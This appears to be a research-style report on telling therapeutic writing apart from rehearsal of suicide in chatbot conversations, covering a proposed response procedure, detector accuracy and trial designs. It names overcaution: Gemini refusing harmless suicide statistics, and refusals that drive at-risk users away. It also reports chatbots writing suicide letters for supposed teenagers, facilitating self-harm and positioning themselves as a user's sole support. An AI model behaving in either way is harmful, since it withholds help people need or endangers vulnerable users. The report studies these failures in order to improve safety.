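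There is better evidence for growth in causal and insight ("cognitive-processing") words as a sign that writing is helping, but it isn't about suicide. Hevey and Wilczkiewicz (2014), in *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits*, randomised 121 people who had just had a heart attack to write about it or about daily events. Three months later, the expressive writers had a better quality of life (d = 0.42). Those whose use of cognitive-processing words grew most between the first and third sessions tended to improve most (r = 0.32), as did those whose use of positive words grew most (r = 0.37).

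Correlations of that size leave about 90% of the variation in improvement unexplained. The writing had no effect on depression or anxiety, and the researchers had excluded people with a psychiatric illness. Both word counts could also be misleading when the writer is suicidal. Someone explaining why they have decided to die will use causal words, and positive words are common at the end of suicide notes. If a chatbot has supplied half the sentences, the counts will partly measure the chatbot's style.

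Other word counts are no more useful. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* found that, among 6,962 young people, the use of words such as "I" and "not" correlated only weakly with suicidality (0.11 and 0.18). *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* found no language feature that marked suicidal thoughts once the researchers had corrected for the number of features tested. A model therefore has to go by what the person means rather than by word counts.

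### A proposed decision procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. It draws on the evidence about writing, rehearsal and chatbots, but nobody has tested whether it prevents harm.

1. Read the whole conversation, and earlier ones if the user has allowed the model to keep them.
2. If the purpose of the writing is still unclear, ask directly. The model can ask whether the person is thinking about suicide, whether they want someone to find the text, and whether they have a time in mind.
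3. Choose one of four responses: help with the writing, help in a safer form, decline the letter while staying with the person, or treat the situation as a crisis.

An incident with the chatbot Ash illustrates the first step. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later mentioned only the shapes and colours, a separate classifier that monitors messages did not react, but Ash understood the code and gave them crisis resources.

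The second step, asking about suicide, is fairly safe. It does not seem to give people the idea, and *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that it may even reduce suicidal thoughts. The question should be plain, because "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is easier to answer honestly than a vague question about safety.

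In the third step, the model should help as usual if the person shows no sign of current risk. It can ask questions, suggest a structure or edit, and let the writer do as much of the writing as they want.

A safer form of writing suits someone who is distressed or brooding but not planning to act. The person could tell a story that continues past the worst moment, describe the events from some distance, for example as an observer would, and stop at a set point, such as after 20 minutes or one draft, as in the original writing trials. None of these features has strong evidence, and in Sbarra's trial the instruction to write a story did not protect people who were searching for meaning. For someone who goes over the same loss every night, a short account of the day might be better.

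If a person wants a letter to be read after their suicide, the model should refuse to draft or edit it, since finishing a nearly complete letter is also a way of preparing for suicide. It should then keep talking with them about what led to the request. It can offer to help them write a message to send a parent tonight saying how bad things are, or a crisis response plan like the ones that helped suicidal soldiers.

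Staying with the person also risks letting the chatbot take the place of other people, so it should ask what makes it hard to tell someone. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that only 173 of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged people to seek help asked what was stopping them.

A crisis response is necessary when the person intends to act soon, has set a time or has the means at hand. The model should postpone the writing and urge them to call emergency services or a crisis line, get near another person and put distance between themselves and the means. It should keep talking with them while they do this.

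### Four requests

If someone wants help with an angry letter to a former partner, says they will never send it and has not mentioned death, the model should simply help. If the separation is recent and the person has rewritten the letter every night for a week, the model could suggest one last draft and then doing something else. A line that says goodbye for good, or tells the former partner not to feel guilty, would justify asking about suicide, because a letter to a former partner can also be a goodbye letter, as Austin Gordon's was.

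The model should also help with a poem about a past crisis, once the writer has said how long ago the crisis was. If it was ten years ago, the writer may be using the poem to make sense of having survived. If it was last week, the model should ask whether the thoughts have come back. Either way, the model can help the writer describe despair vividly without adding detail about the attempt, because that detail might serve as rehearsal. The poem also doesn't need a hopeful ending, since GPT-4o's optimistic rewrites discouraged some students.

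A model should be slow to question a user who is writing fiction. Novelists have good reasons to write about suicide, and a model can help with a character's feelings and the effect on other people while leaving out the method. A question becomes reasonable if the character takes on the user's own family and circumstances, or if the user comes to care only about the character's farewell letter. The model will sometimes misjudge this. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) revised their annotation system many times to distinguish role play from users' true statements, and still found it imperfect.

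The hardest request to judge is for a letter that parents will find after the writer's death. It can be innocent, since a person with a terminal illness might want to leave one. Stamatis's team instructed the screening model not to flag such end-of-life planning. If the conversation leaves doubt, the model should ask before refusing.

If the person is thinking of suicide, the model should say briefly that it won't help with the letter, then ask when the thoughts got worse and what they want their parents to understand. If the person has a time or a means, the model should move straight to the crisis response. If they decline a crisis line, it should keep talking with them and raise the subject again later.

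### How chatbots respond to people at risk

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, reported that ChatGPT had written suicide letters to parents, siblings and friends for researchers posing as 13-year-olds. This took little prompting, according to *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). The test showed that the chatbot would write such letters for a supposed child, but not how often.

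Stamatis and colleagues later put ten of the same group's prompts about suicide and self-harm to several models, 100 times each. Another language model judged 12% of GPT-5's replies harmful, 44% of GPT-5.1's, 29% of GPT-5.2's, about 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 0.4% of Ash's. The newer versions of GPT-5 did worse than the original on this test. The percentages cover all ten prompts together, so they don't show how often a model would write a goodbye letter.

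Chatbots can also be too cautious. O'Brien and Ortutay describe a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide. All three regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions. Gemini also often refused harmless ones, including requests for basic statistics. The lead researcher, Ryan McBain, thought Google might have "gone overboard".

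Testing a model with single questions can't show how its responses change during a conversation. In July 2025, Judd and colleagues had 43 clinicians and trainees play fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Each message introduced one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or a previous suicide attempt. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. But the conversation also got longer with each new risk factor, so the model may have been responding to length instead of danger.

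More recent chatbots mostly keep talking but often stop recommending help. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, and 73% of the first replies asked about the user's safety, but the chatbots differed greatly after that.

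| Chatbot | Still recommended help after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 5% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 97% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 97% | 83% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 91% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76% |

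In all five model lines where the researchers tested two versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its recommendation almost every time but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the recommendation after one refusal but asked about safety in every reply. Nobody knows which approach leads more people to get help, so stopping sooner isn't necessarily worse.

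The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support. This is the danger in staying with a person, and it resembles what Sophie Rottenberg's mother complained about. The chatbots responded somewhat to severity. They brought up help again in 68% of conversations that began with an intention to act, and in 40% of those that began with a passive wish to be dead.

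The simulated user gave stock refusals and never asked for help with writing, so the study doesn't show what the chatbots would do with a letter. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that companies may add to their apps.

Moore and colleagues studied real conversations from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm they connected with a chatbot. Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o. In 69 messages, users expressed suicidal thoughts or a desire for self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings after 66% of these, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56%.

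The paper also reports that the chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10% of the messages. That figure is probably too high. Another model labelled the replies, and when the researchers checked ten it had labelled as facilitating self-harm, a majority of human raters agreed with only three of the labels. The conversations also came from people who had been harmed, so they can't show how often chatbots respond badly to users in general.

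### How well detectors work

The best evidence from ordinary use is the study of 20,000 conversations with Ash from September and December 2025. Blinded clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The screening model had flagged all six, a sensitivity of 100%, and five of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%. Six of its 11 flags were therefore correct, a positive predictive value of 54.5%.

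Six cases are too few to establish a sensitivity of 100%, and the true figure could be as low as 54%. Across all 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the separate classifier had missed, and the chatbot had provided crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury. The results are encouraging, but four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, and all the users had agreed to share their data.

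The study tested whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not whether writing was therapeutic. Flagging a diary entry about wanting to die and flagging a goodbye letter would both count as correct, even though a model should usually help with the first and decline the second. A chatbot can use a detector like this to decide when to look more closely, but it needs another way to decide how to respond.

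Moore's team used a narrower rule. Their system counted only explicit present or future intentions, and excluded song lyrics and pasted documents addressed to someone else. Two of the researchers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it flagged, or 85%. This check covered only flagged messages, so it doesn't show how many real statements of intent the system missed.

Excluding lyrics made sense for researchers counting clear statements, and it would spare songwriters and poets from false alarms. But a chatbot following the same rule would ignore a goodbye letter to parents that a user had pasted in for editing. It could safely exclude lyrics only if it also asked what pasted letters were for.

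Song and colleagues tried the opposite extreme in one test, telling GPT-5 to be highly sensitive and to treat even stories or metaphors of suffering as signs of risk. It caught 99.98% of suicidal Reddit posts, but the paper's scores imply that only about 55% of the posts it flagged were suicidal. If the test had equal numbers of suicidal and ordinary posts, as the full dataset did, GPT-5 must have flagged about four in five of the ordinary posts, which came from a forum for teenagers.

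With more balanced instructions, about 86% of GPT-5's flags were correct, but it caught only 85% of the suicidal posts. The difference was larger on 1,605 posts, written by a language model, that only hinted at suicidal thoughts. GPT-5 caught 99% of these with the sensitive instructions and 52% with the balanced ones. Neither set would be a good basis for refusing to help, because the sensitive instructions would turn away most people who write about ordinary unhappiness and the balanced ones would miss about half of the people who only hint at suicidal thoughts.

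Song's team got much better results by combining several models, which scored about 98% on Reddit posts on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. But the posts were labelled according to the forum they appeared in, not a clinician's assessment. Telling posts on a suicide support forum from posts on a teenagers' forum is easier than telling which of two sad letters is therapeutic and which is rehearsal.

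### The cost of each error

Because a missed plan can lead to a death and a false alarm usually can't, there is good reason to accept many more false alarms than missed plans. But false alarms also harm people, and how much depends on what the model does after raising one.

A model's refusal can stop someone from doing therapeutic work that would help them. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) points out that therapy often requires people to stay with distressing material, and argues that models trained to be safe and helpful disrupt this process by protecting people from that material. The argument is strongest for treatments such as written exposure therapy, and weaker for someone writing alone, who has no therapist to help if staying with a distressing memory goes badly.

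A false alarm can also drive people away. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including mental health professionals and people who use chatbots for support. It found that the experience of a refusal includes what the user expected beforehand, the wording, the referral and what happens afterwards. A person who has just described the worst night of their life may take a stock message as rejection. Judd and colleagues similarly say that users may interpret a chatbot's withdrawal as stigma and a reason not to seek help again.

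One of the three Ash conversations counted as failures shows how hard it can be to classify an error. The user had an urge to self-harm, and the chatbot talked it through without mentioning a crisis line. The user later reported feeling much better and said the urge had gone. The chatbot broke the rule about mentioning crisis resources but may still have done what the person needed. One user's feedback doesn't prove that the rule is unnecessary, though, and this user had received crisis resources a week earlier.

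False alarms also take up reviewers' time, and a system that alerts them to every sad poem will eventually make them slower to notice a real suicide plan. In September, Stamatis's team sent clinicians every conversation that the screening model had flagged in at least one of four runs and the classifier had missed. The clinicians found no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of the 276. They could not keep up with the reviews, so the team then required flags in three of the four runs.

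Declining to help write a goodbye letter does less harm to the family than it might seem to. The review *Who leaves a suicide note?* reports no difference in mental health between bereaved people who received a note and those who did not, except that people who had expected a message and got none fared worse. Many people who are thinking about suicide never attempt it, which also weakens the argument that the family deserves a kind letter because the death will happen anyway.

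However, a model that checked for warning signs only when someone asked for a letter would miss most people at risk. *Child and Adolescent Suicide in the Broader Area of Athens, Greece* cites European studies in which 25% to 37% of people who died by suicide had left a note.

Given these two errors, a model should need less evidence to ask a direct question than to withdraw help. Asking does little harm, so a model can do it on evidence as weak as one ambiguous line in a poem. It should have better evidence before it withdraws help, and the person's answer will often supply it. But a writer who has to confirm that they are safe after every verse may give up on the poem, so the model should ask once, accept a believable answer and ask again only if something changes.

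## What studies would validate the distinction

Nobody has yet shown that clinicians or models can reliably tell therapeutic writing from rehearsal of self-harm, or that trying to do so helps anyone. Researchers would need evidence for four claims:

1. Clinicians agree on which writing is rehearsal.
2. A model gives the same answers as the clinicians.
3. The label "rehearsal" predicts what happens to the writer.
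4. People are better off if a chatbot acts on the label.

Any of these could be true while the next is false. Clinicians could agree with one another and still be wrong about who is in danger, and a model could reproduce their judgments perfectly, including the mistakes. Even an accurate label would be useless if the chatbot had nothing better to offer the people given that label.

### Whether clinicians agree

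To test whether clinicians agree on the distinction, researchers could collect several hundred requests for help with personal writing and have at least three clinicians rate each one without knowing the others' ratings, the model's label or what later happened to the writer. Because a text can be both therapeutic and rehearsal, the clinicians should rate the two separately and be allowed to answer "can't tell". They could rate each request after reading only the draft, again after reading the whole conversation, and again after reading the writer's own explanation. A sharp rise in agreement at the last step would support asking people what their writing is for.

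The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of agreement when one answer is very common. Suppose two clinicians each label a random 5% of texts as rehearsal. They would still agree on 90.5% of texts, nearly always because both had said "not rehearsal". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the clinicians agreed on 93% of texts, kappa would be (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

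Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in practice. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and two experts judged whether a counsellor's replies were harmful in 100 dialogues. The model agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Clinicians' agreement about suicide risk in chats varies widely between studies. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), four counsellors with psychology training rated real chats from a German crisis service for young people. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each conversation for how safely the chatbot responded to a simulated user. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated single replies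 to messages about mental health problems.

| Study | Material | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 100 real crisis chats | The user's level of suicide risk | α = 0.63 to 0.91 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 simulated chats | The chatbot's safety | α = 0.77 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 single replies | The reply's quality and potential harm | ICC = 0.09 to 0.30 |

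Krippendorff's alpha (α) resembles kappa but works for any number of raters, and researchers often regard values below 0.67 as too low to support conclusions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. The psychiatrists agreed poorly by both measures, and replies about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed about most.

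Raters probably agree more when the questions are specific. Bentley's clinicians used a 30-item form about concrete behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and their ratings matched about 75% of the time. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier test of the same evaluation in which clinicians' ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, although the conversations also changed between the two tests. Thomas's raters agreed perfectly on whether a user heard voices but much less on whether the user was hopeless (0.62). A definition of rehearsal should therefore rely on things a reader can check, such as whether the writer has set a date or wants someone to find the text after their death.

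Better instructions may not resolve every disagreement between raters. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study practised together for 90 minutes beforehand and still disagreed in consistent directions. One of them gave 92% of the replies a score of 2 out of 5 for respecting the limits of an AI's role, and explained in an interview that a good reply had to remind the user that it came from an AI. Another thought it was enough for a reply not to claim to be therapy and to suggest professional help, so an average of their scores represents neither view.

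Clinicians might be similarly divided about someone who says drafting a goodbye letter calms them. Researchers should ask the clinicians for their reasons and publish each clinician's ratings alongside the majority view.

Clinicians also tend to agree least about people at intermediate risk. *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment* cites an experiment in which psychotherapists who classified written case descriptions agreed less about moderate risk than about low or high risk. A test of mostly obvious cases would therefore overstate how well clinicians agree about the ambiguous letters and poems for which a chatbot most needs guidance.

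### Whether a model matches the clinicians

The test of a model should use real conversations that played no part in training it or adjusting its instructions. No user should have writing in both the training and test sets, or the model might recognise the writer rather than identify the purpose of the writing. The test should also include pairs that look alike, such as an unsent letter to a former partner and a goodbye letter to one. A model that does well overall but fails on these pairs has probably learned to detect sadness rather than the purpose of the writing.

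Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. Bentley and colleagues instructed simulated users to be more or less open about suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of the users' openness matched the instructions only 37% of the time. Real people may also hint at suicide in ways that a simulation never produces.

High average agreement can also hide dangerous mistakes. In the same study, four language models agreed with the clinicians' majority view about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Yet the models identified only 77% to 85% of the chatbot behaviour that the clinicians considered highly harmful. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the evaluation, so the results also need checking with outside clinicians.

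A model can be perfectly consistent and still miss most of what it is meant to detect. Thomas and colleagues had Mixtral, an older open model, rate each chat 30 times. With one set of instructions and the randomness turned off, it gave the same high-risk ratings every time but identified only 5% of the high-risk cases.

A company may also measure a model against its own standard. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. That is evidence that the model moved towards the standard, but it doesn't show what happened to the users.

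Because rehearsal is probably rare, building a test set with plenty of it is an efficient way to check labels, but a detector's flags will be right far more often in that set than in ordinary use. For *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, three clinical psychologists checked a similarly selected sample of 600 real chats from a crisis service, with 200 each from the non-suicidal, general-risk and imminent-risk groups.

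Nobody knows how common rehearsal is, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 writing requests are rehearsal, and that a model detects rehearsal with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

- The model correctly flags 90% of the 1,000 rehearsal cases, which is 900.
- It wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000 requests, which is 4,950.
- Of its 5,850 flags, 900 are right, so its positive predictive value is about 15%.

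In a test set that was half rehearsal, 95% of the same model's flags would be right. Where rehearsal is rarer and only 15% of flags are right, catching every case would raise that share to just 17%, while raising specificity to 99% would raise it to 48%. A flag that is right 15% of the time could justify asking a direct question, but not refusing to help.

To find the cases the model missed, researchers would also have to read requests it had not flagged. If 1% of requests involved rehearsal, clinicians would need to read about 10,000 randomly chosen requests to find 100 cases. If the model had flagged 90 of them, its true sensitivity could still be between about 82% and 95%.

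### Whether the label predicts what happens to the writer

Attempts to predict suicide have a poor record. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that mostly used health records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital after harming themselves. About 6% of the people flagged for suicide later died by suicide, and about 17% of those flagged for self-harm later went to hospital for it. The reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

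Much of the difficulty is that these events are rare. Spittal's team calculated how often an algorithm's flags would be correct if it flagged future cases ten times as often as other people, which is slightly better than most of the algorithms they reviewed. Among people who had recently left hospital after self-harm, 66% of flags for further self-harm within a year would be correct, and 17% of flags for suicide. In the general population, only 0.1% of flags for suicide would be correct.

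A label based on what someone wrote tonight might predict better than health records, which don't contain tonight's plans. But a chatbot needs a prediction for the next few hours or days, and fewer suicides and attempts occur in that time than in a year. A first study would therefore have to measure more common outcomes, such as a stronger wish to die or a new preparatory act.

Researchers could recruit adults who already use a chatbot for personal writing and who agree to share that writing for a month. Each day, participants would answer a few questions about any wish to die, intention to act or preparations. Researchers would ask about suicide attempts after three, six and twelve months, and check hospital records if participants allowed it. They could compare the days after a person wrote something the model labelled rehearsal with the days after the same person wrote something else.

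The comparison must control for how suicidal the person felt before starting to write. Otherwise the label would predict danger simply because people who already felt more suicidal wrote more desperate things. The label should also predict danger over the following week better than the person's answer to "How much do you want to die today?" If the answer predicted it just as well, a chatbot would do better to ask the question than to classify the writing.

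Daily surveys about suicide are feasible. In Harvard University's *Digital Narrative Bibliotherapy as a Scalable Intervention for Suicidal Thoughts*, people from an online support community read a first-person story about suicide every day for two weeks. The stories had positive endings and came from people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Readers rated their desire to die before and after each story, while a waiting-list group gave one rating a day. A writing study could use the same before-and-after ratings to separate the immediate reaction from any change over the two weeks.

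The Harvard trial also shows how much data a study can lose. Of the 864 people who consented, 528 answered the main question at least once during the two weeks. The 336 who never answered it may have been in more danger than those who did.

Safety measures can distort the results too. If a worrying answer leads to a call from a crisis service, and the call prevents a suicide attempt, the label will look like a false alarm. Researchers can't withhold the call, but they can base it on survey answers instead of the label, use the same rule for everyone, and count the calls as an outcome.

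Even a label that predicted attempts well would not prove that the writing had contributed to them.

### Whether acting on the label helps

Only a randomised trial could show that acting on the label leaves people better off. Researchers would randomly assign people, not single conversations, because one reply can affect how a user behaves in the next session. Three groups would be useful:

- For one group, the chatbot labels the writing and chooses its response accordingly.
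- For another, it asks everyone who writes about distress whether they are suicidal, and offers them all the same safer form of writing.
- The last group gets the chatbot's existing behaviour.

In every group, the chatbot would decline to help with a letter meant for use after a suicide, and would respond to immediate danger.

The most important comparison is the group in which everyone gets the same offer. Spittal and colleagues similarly recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering effective aftercare, without first sorting patients by risk. If giving everyone the same offer worked as well for writing as sorting people by label, there would be no good reason to accept the label's errors.

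An Australian trial shows why a control group is necessary. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* (2018) randomly assigned 418 adults with suicidal thoughts to six weeks of online self-help or an equally long course on healthy living. The severity of suicidal thinking fell by 0.56 standard deviations after the programme and 0.77 after a year, but the groups did not reliably differ. A company that only compared its users before and after introducing a safeguard could wrongly credit the safeguard with this kind of improvement.

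User preferences can't replace this kind of trial. When OpenAI tested "safety summaries" as part of its work on recognising risk that becomes clear only over time, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary conversations worse, but it doesn't show that they protect anyone.

The trial would need to be large. Suppose that acting on the label improves people's scores by d = 0.15, the average benefit Frattaroli found for expressive writing. To have the usual 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size, at the usual .05 significance level, each group would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15², or about 700 people. If 46% of participants dropped out by the end of the programme, as in the Australian trial, researchers would need to recruit about 1,300 per group.

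Serious harm is even harder to detect. If one way of responding doubled the rate of serious events, such as suicide attempts, from 1% to 2%, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the increase.

To justify using the label, researchers should also show that people whose writing is labelled rehearsal need a different response from everyone else, which requires comparing how much a response benefits each group. Detecting a difference of 0.15 between the two benefits takes about four times as many people as detecting a benefit of 0.15, even if half of the participants have the label, and far more if only 1% do.

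Trials of this size are ambitious but possible. According to NEJM Clinician, a Belgian trial of online therapy recruited 724 people from a suicide helpline's website, 46% of whom had attempted suicide before. With equal groups and no dropouts, that would be enough people to detect an effect size of about 0.21. A large chatbot company could reach many more people, though they would have to agree to take part.

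### Protecting participants

Existing trials show that suicidal people can take part in online research with reasonable precautions. In the Australian trial, everyone had to contact a telephone counselling service before starting and get a code, which let the service and the researchers communicate without names. At each assessment, participants who scored high on any of three questions about suicidal thoughts were told to contact the service. Those who hadn't done so within two days got a reminder, and the service tried to reach them if they had left a number.

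Twenty-three participants reported a suicide attempt during the study, 12 in the self-help group and 11 in the control group. The similar counts are encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The trial had about 210 people per group and would have needed about 390 to detect even a doubling from 5.5% to 11%. Two-thirds of participants were missing after a year, and those who dropped out had been more depressed and anxious at the start. The researchers also had no way to count suicides.

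More people triggered the safety procedure in the self-help group than in the other group (59 compared with 37). The self-help group began with more intense suicidal thoughts, which may explain the difference, but a monitoring committee should investigate such a gap while a trial is still running.

Precautions also change who takes part. Fewer than half of the 995 people who consented contacted the counselling service to get their code. Harvard University excluded anyone who rated their intention to act at 7 or more out of 10. These rules are sensible, but the results may not apply to the people a chatbot most needs to recognise.

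Some treatments use participants' answers to decide who gets extra help. *Internet-based transdiagnostic treatment for emotional disorders in Arabic- and Farsi-speaking refugees* (Boettcher, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned trial in which people with mild suicidal ideation would receive a safety-planning module, and therapists could add it later for others. The trial excluded people with serious ideation or a suicide attempt in the past year. Therapists would send feedback within 48 hours of a session, which is far too slow for someone writing a goodbye letter, so a writing trial would need staff available at all hours.

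Boettcher's team also planned to keep assessing people after the investigators stopped their treatment. A writing trial should do the same, because outcomes matter most for people whose participation ends after a crisis.

Veeva lists a 364-person trial of therapy by chat or phone in which clients make a safety plan and recount a recent suicidal crisis. Researchers could use that format for an early study, with a therapist present, before testing a chatbot on its own.

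### Measuring negative effects

Trials of digital treatments seldom look carefully for harm. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* (Dülsen and Baumeister, 2024) reviewed 17 trials. All of them gave enough information to calculate dropout rates, but only six gave further details about negative effects, and only one used a validated questionnaire designed to find them.

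On that questionnaire, 39% of the treatment group and 29% of the control group reported a negative effect, such as disturbed sleep or more anxiety. The difference was not statistically significant. If the researchers had asked only the treated participants, they might have blamed the treatment for problems that were also common in the control group.

Three trials reported that between 0% and 3% of people who finished treatment got worse. In two of these trials, counting everyone who was missing as worse raised the rate from 3% to 12% in one and from 0% to 11% in the other. The true rate probably lies in between, and a writing trial should report both figures.

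The study should also measure harms that a depression questionnaire would miss. A refusal might make someone feel rejected or abandon writing that was helping. A sympathetic chatbot might make someone less likely to tell another person, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes happened to her daughter. Researchers could ask every participant whether they had told anyone how they felt and, if so, whom.

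It is easy to read too much into a trial with no serious events. Suppose nobody attempted suicide in a group of 47 people, the size of the writing group in the completed Fort Hood trial. That result would be compatible with a true rate of about 6%, because at a rate of 6.2% a group that small would still have no attempts about 5% of the time. The highest rate compatible with zero events is roughly 3 divided by the number of people, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 people with no events.

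Taylor, Helliwell and colleagues (2025), in *iMAgery Focused Therapy for PSychosis (iMAPS-2)*, tested a therapy that changes distressing mental images and concluded that the trial demonstrated its safety. The trial had 45 participants, about 30 of whom received the therapy, and excluded people at acute risk of suicide. Two of those who received the therapy had serious adverse events, which the researchers judged unrelated to it. The trial shows that such a study is practical, but it leaves the safety question open because two events among about 30 people are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 22%.

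### Ethical limits

Researchers can't ethically randomise people to write a goodbye letter, or suicidal people to use a chatbot that helps them write one, because writing the letter might make suicide more likely. The claim that the letter acts as a "rehearsal" and raises the risk of suicide will therefore have to rest on indirect evidence.

A change in company policy could provide an indirect test. If a company began refusing these requests on a known date, researchers could compare users who asked shortly before with users who asked shortly after. They would have to link conversations to health records, and the company might have changed other things about the model in the same update. The comparison would still provide stronger evidence than the lawsuits can.

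Studies of private writing need the writers' informed consent. Thomas and colleagues relied on the crisis service's terms of service, which said that the service might use data for research without identifying anyone. An ethics committee approved this, and the researchers removed identifying details. But some users were as young as 14, and they were looking for help, so many had probably not read the terms. Personal letters are also hard to make anonymous, and they often contain secrets about parents or partners who have not consented.

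Researchers could ask for consent before a crisis or after it has passed, and let participants choose which conversations to share. Asking people in the middle of a crisis is not a good alternative. Asking afterwards leaves out everyone who has died. Their families could donate conversations, as Rottenberg's parents did when they gave her log to NPR, but this would be without the writer's consent.

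If researchers ask beforehand, people who hide their suicidal thoughts are unlikely to volunteer, and those who do volunteer may write more cautiously if they know somebody will read their writing. Researchers still have to tell volunteers who will read it, how soon, and what that person will do if they find a goodbye letter.

### Results that would count against the distinction

If clinicians who had seen the whole conversation and the writer's own explanation still could not agree on which writing was "rehearsal", the term would be too vague to use as a label. If they agreed only when the writer had stated an intention to die, a chatbot should respond to that stated intention rather than try to infer a purpose from the writing.

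Even if clinicians disagreed, developers could still train a detector directly on what happened to writers. They would need a great many outcomes, and the record of suicide prediction gives little reason for optimism.

The most damaging result for the theory would be if the follow-up study found that people whose writing was labelled rehearsal fared no worse than equally suicidal people whose writing was labelled therapeutic. The label would then be measuring only distress. It would also count against the theory if the rehearsal group's intention to act fell after writing and stayed lower for weeks. A few hours of calm would not, since relief may be part of what draws people back to images of suicide.

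The label could also pass all of these tests and still fail in the randomised trial. If asking everyone about suicide and offering everyone the same help worked as well as sorting the writing, chatbots would not need to sort it, even if they could do so accurately.
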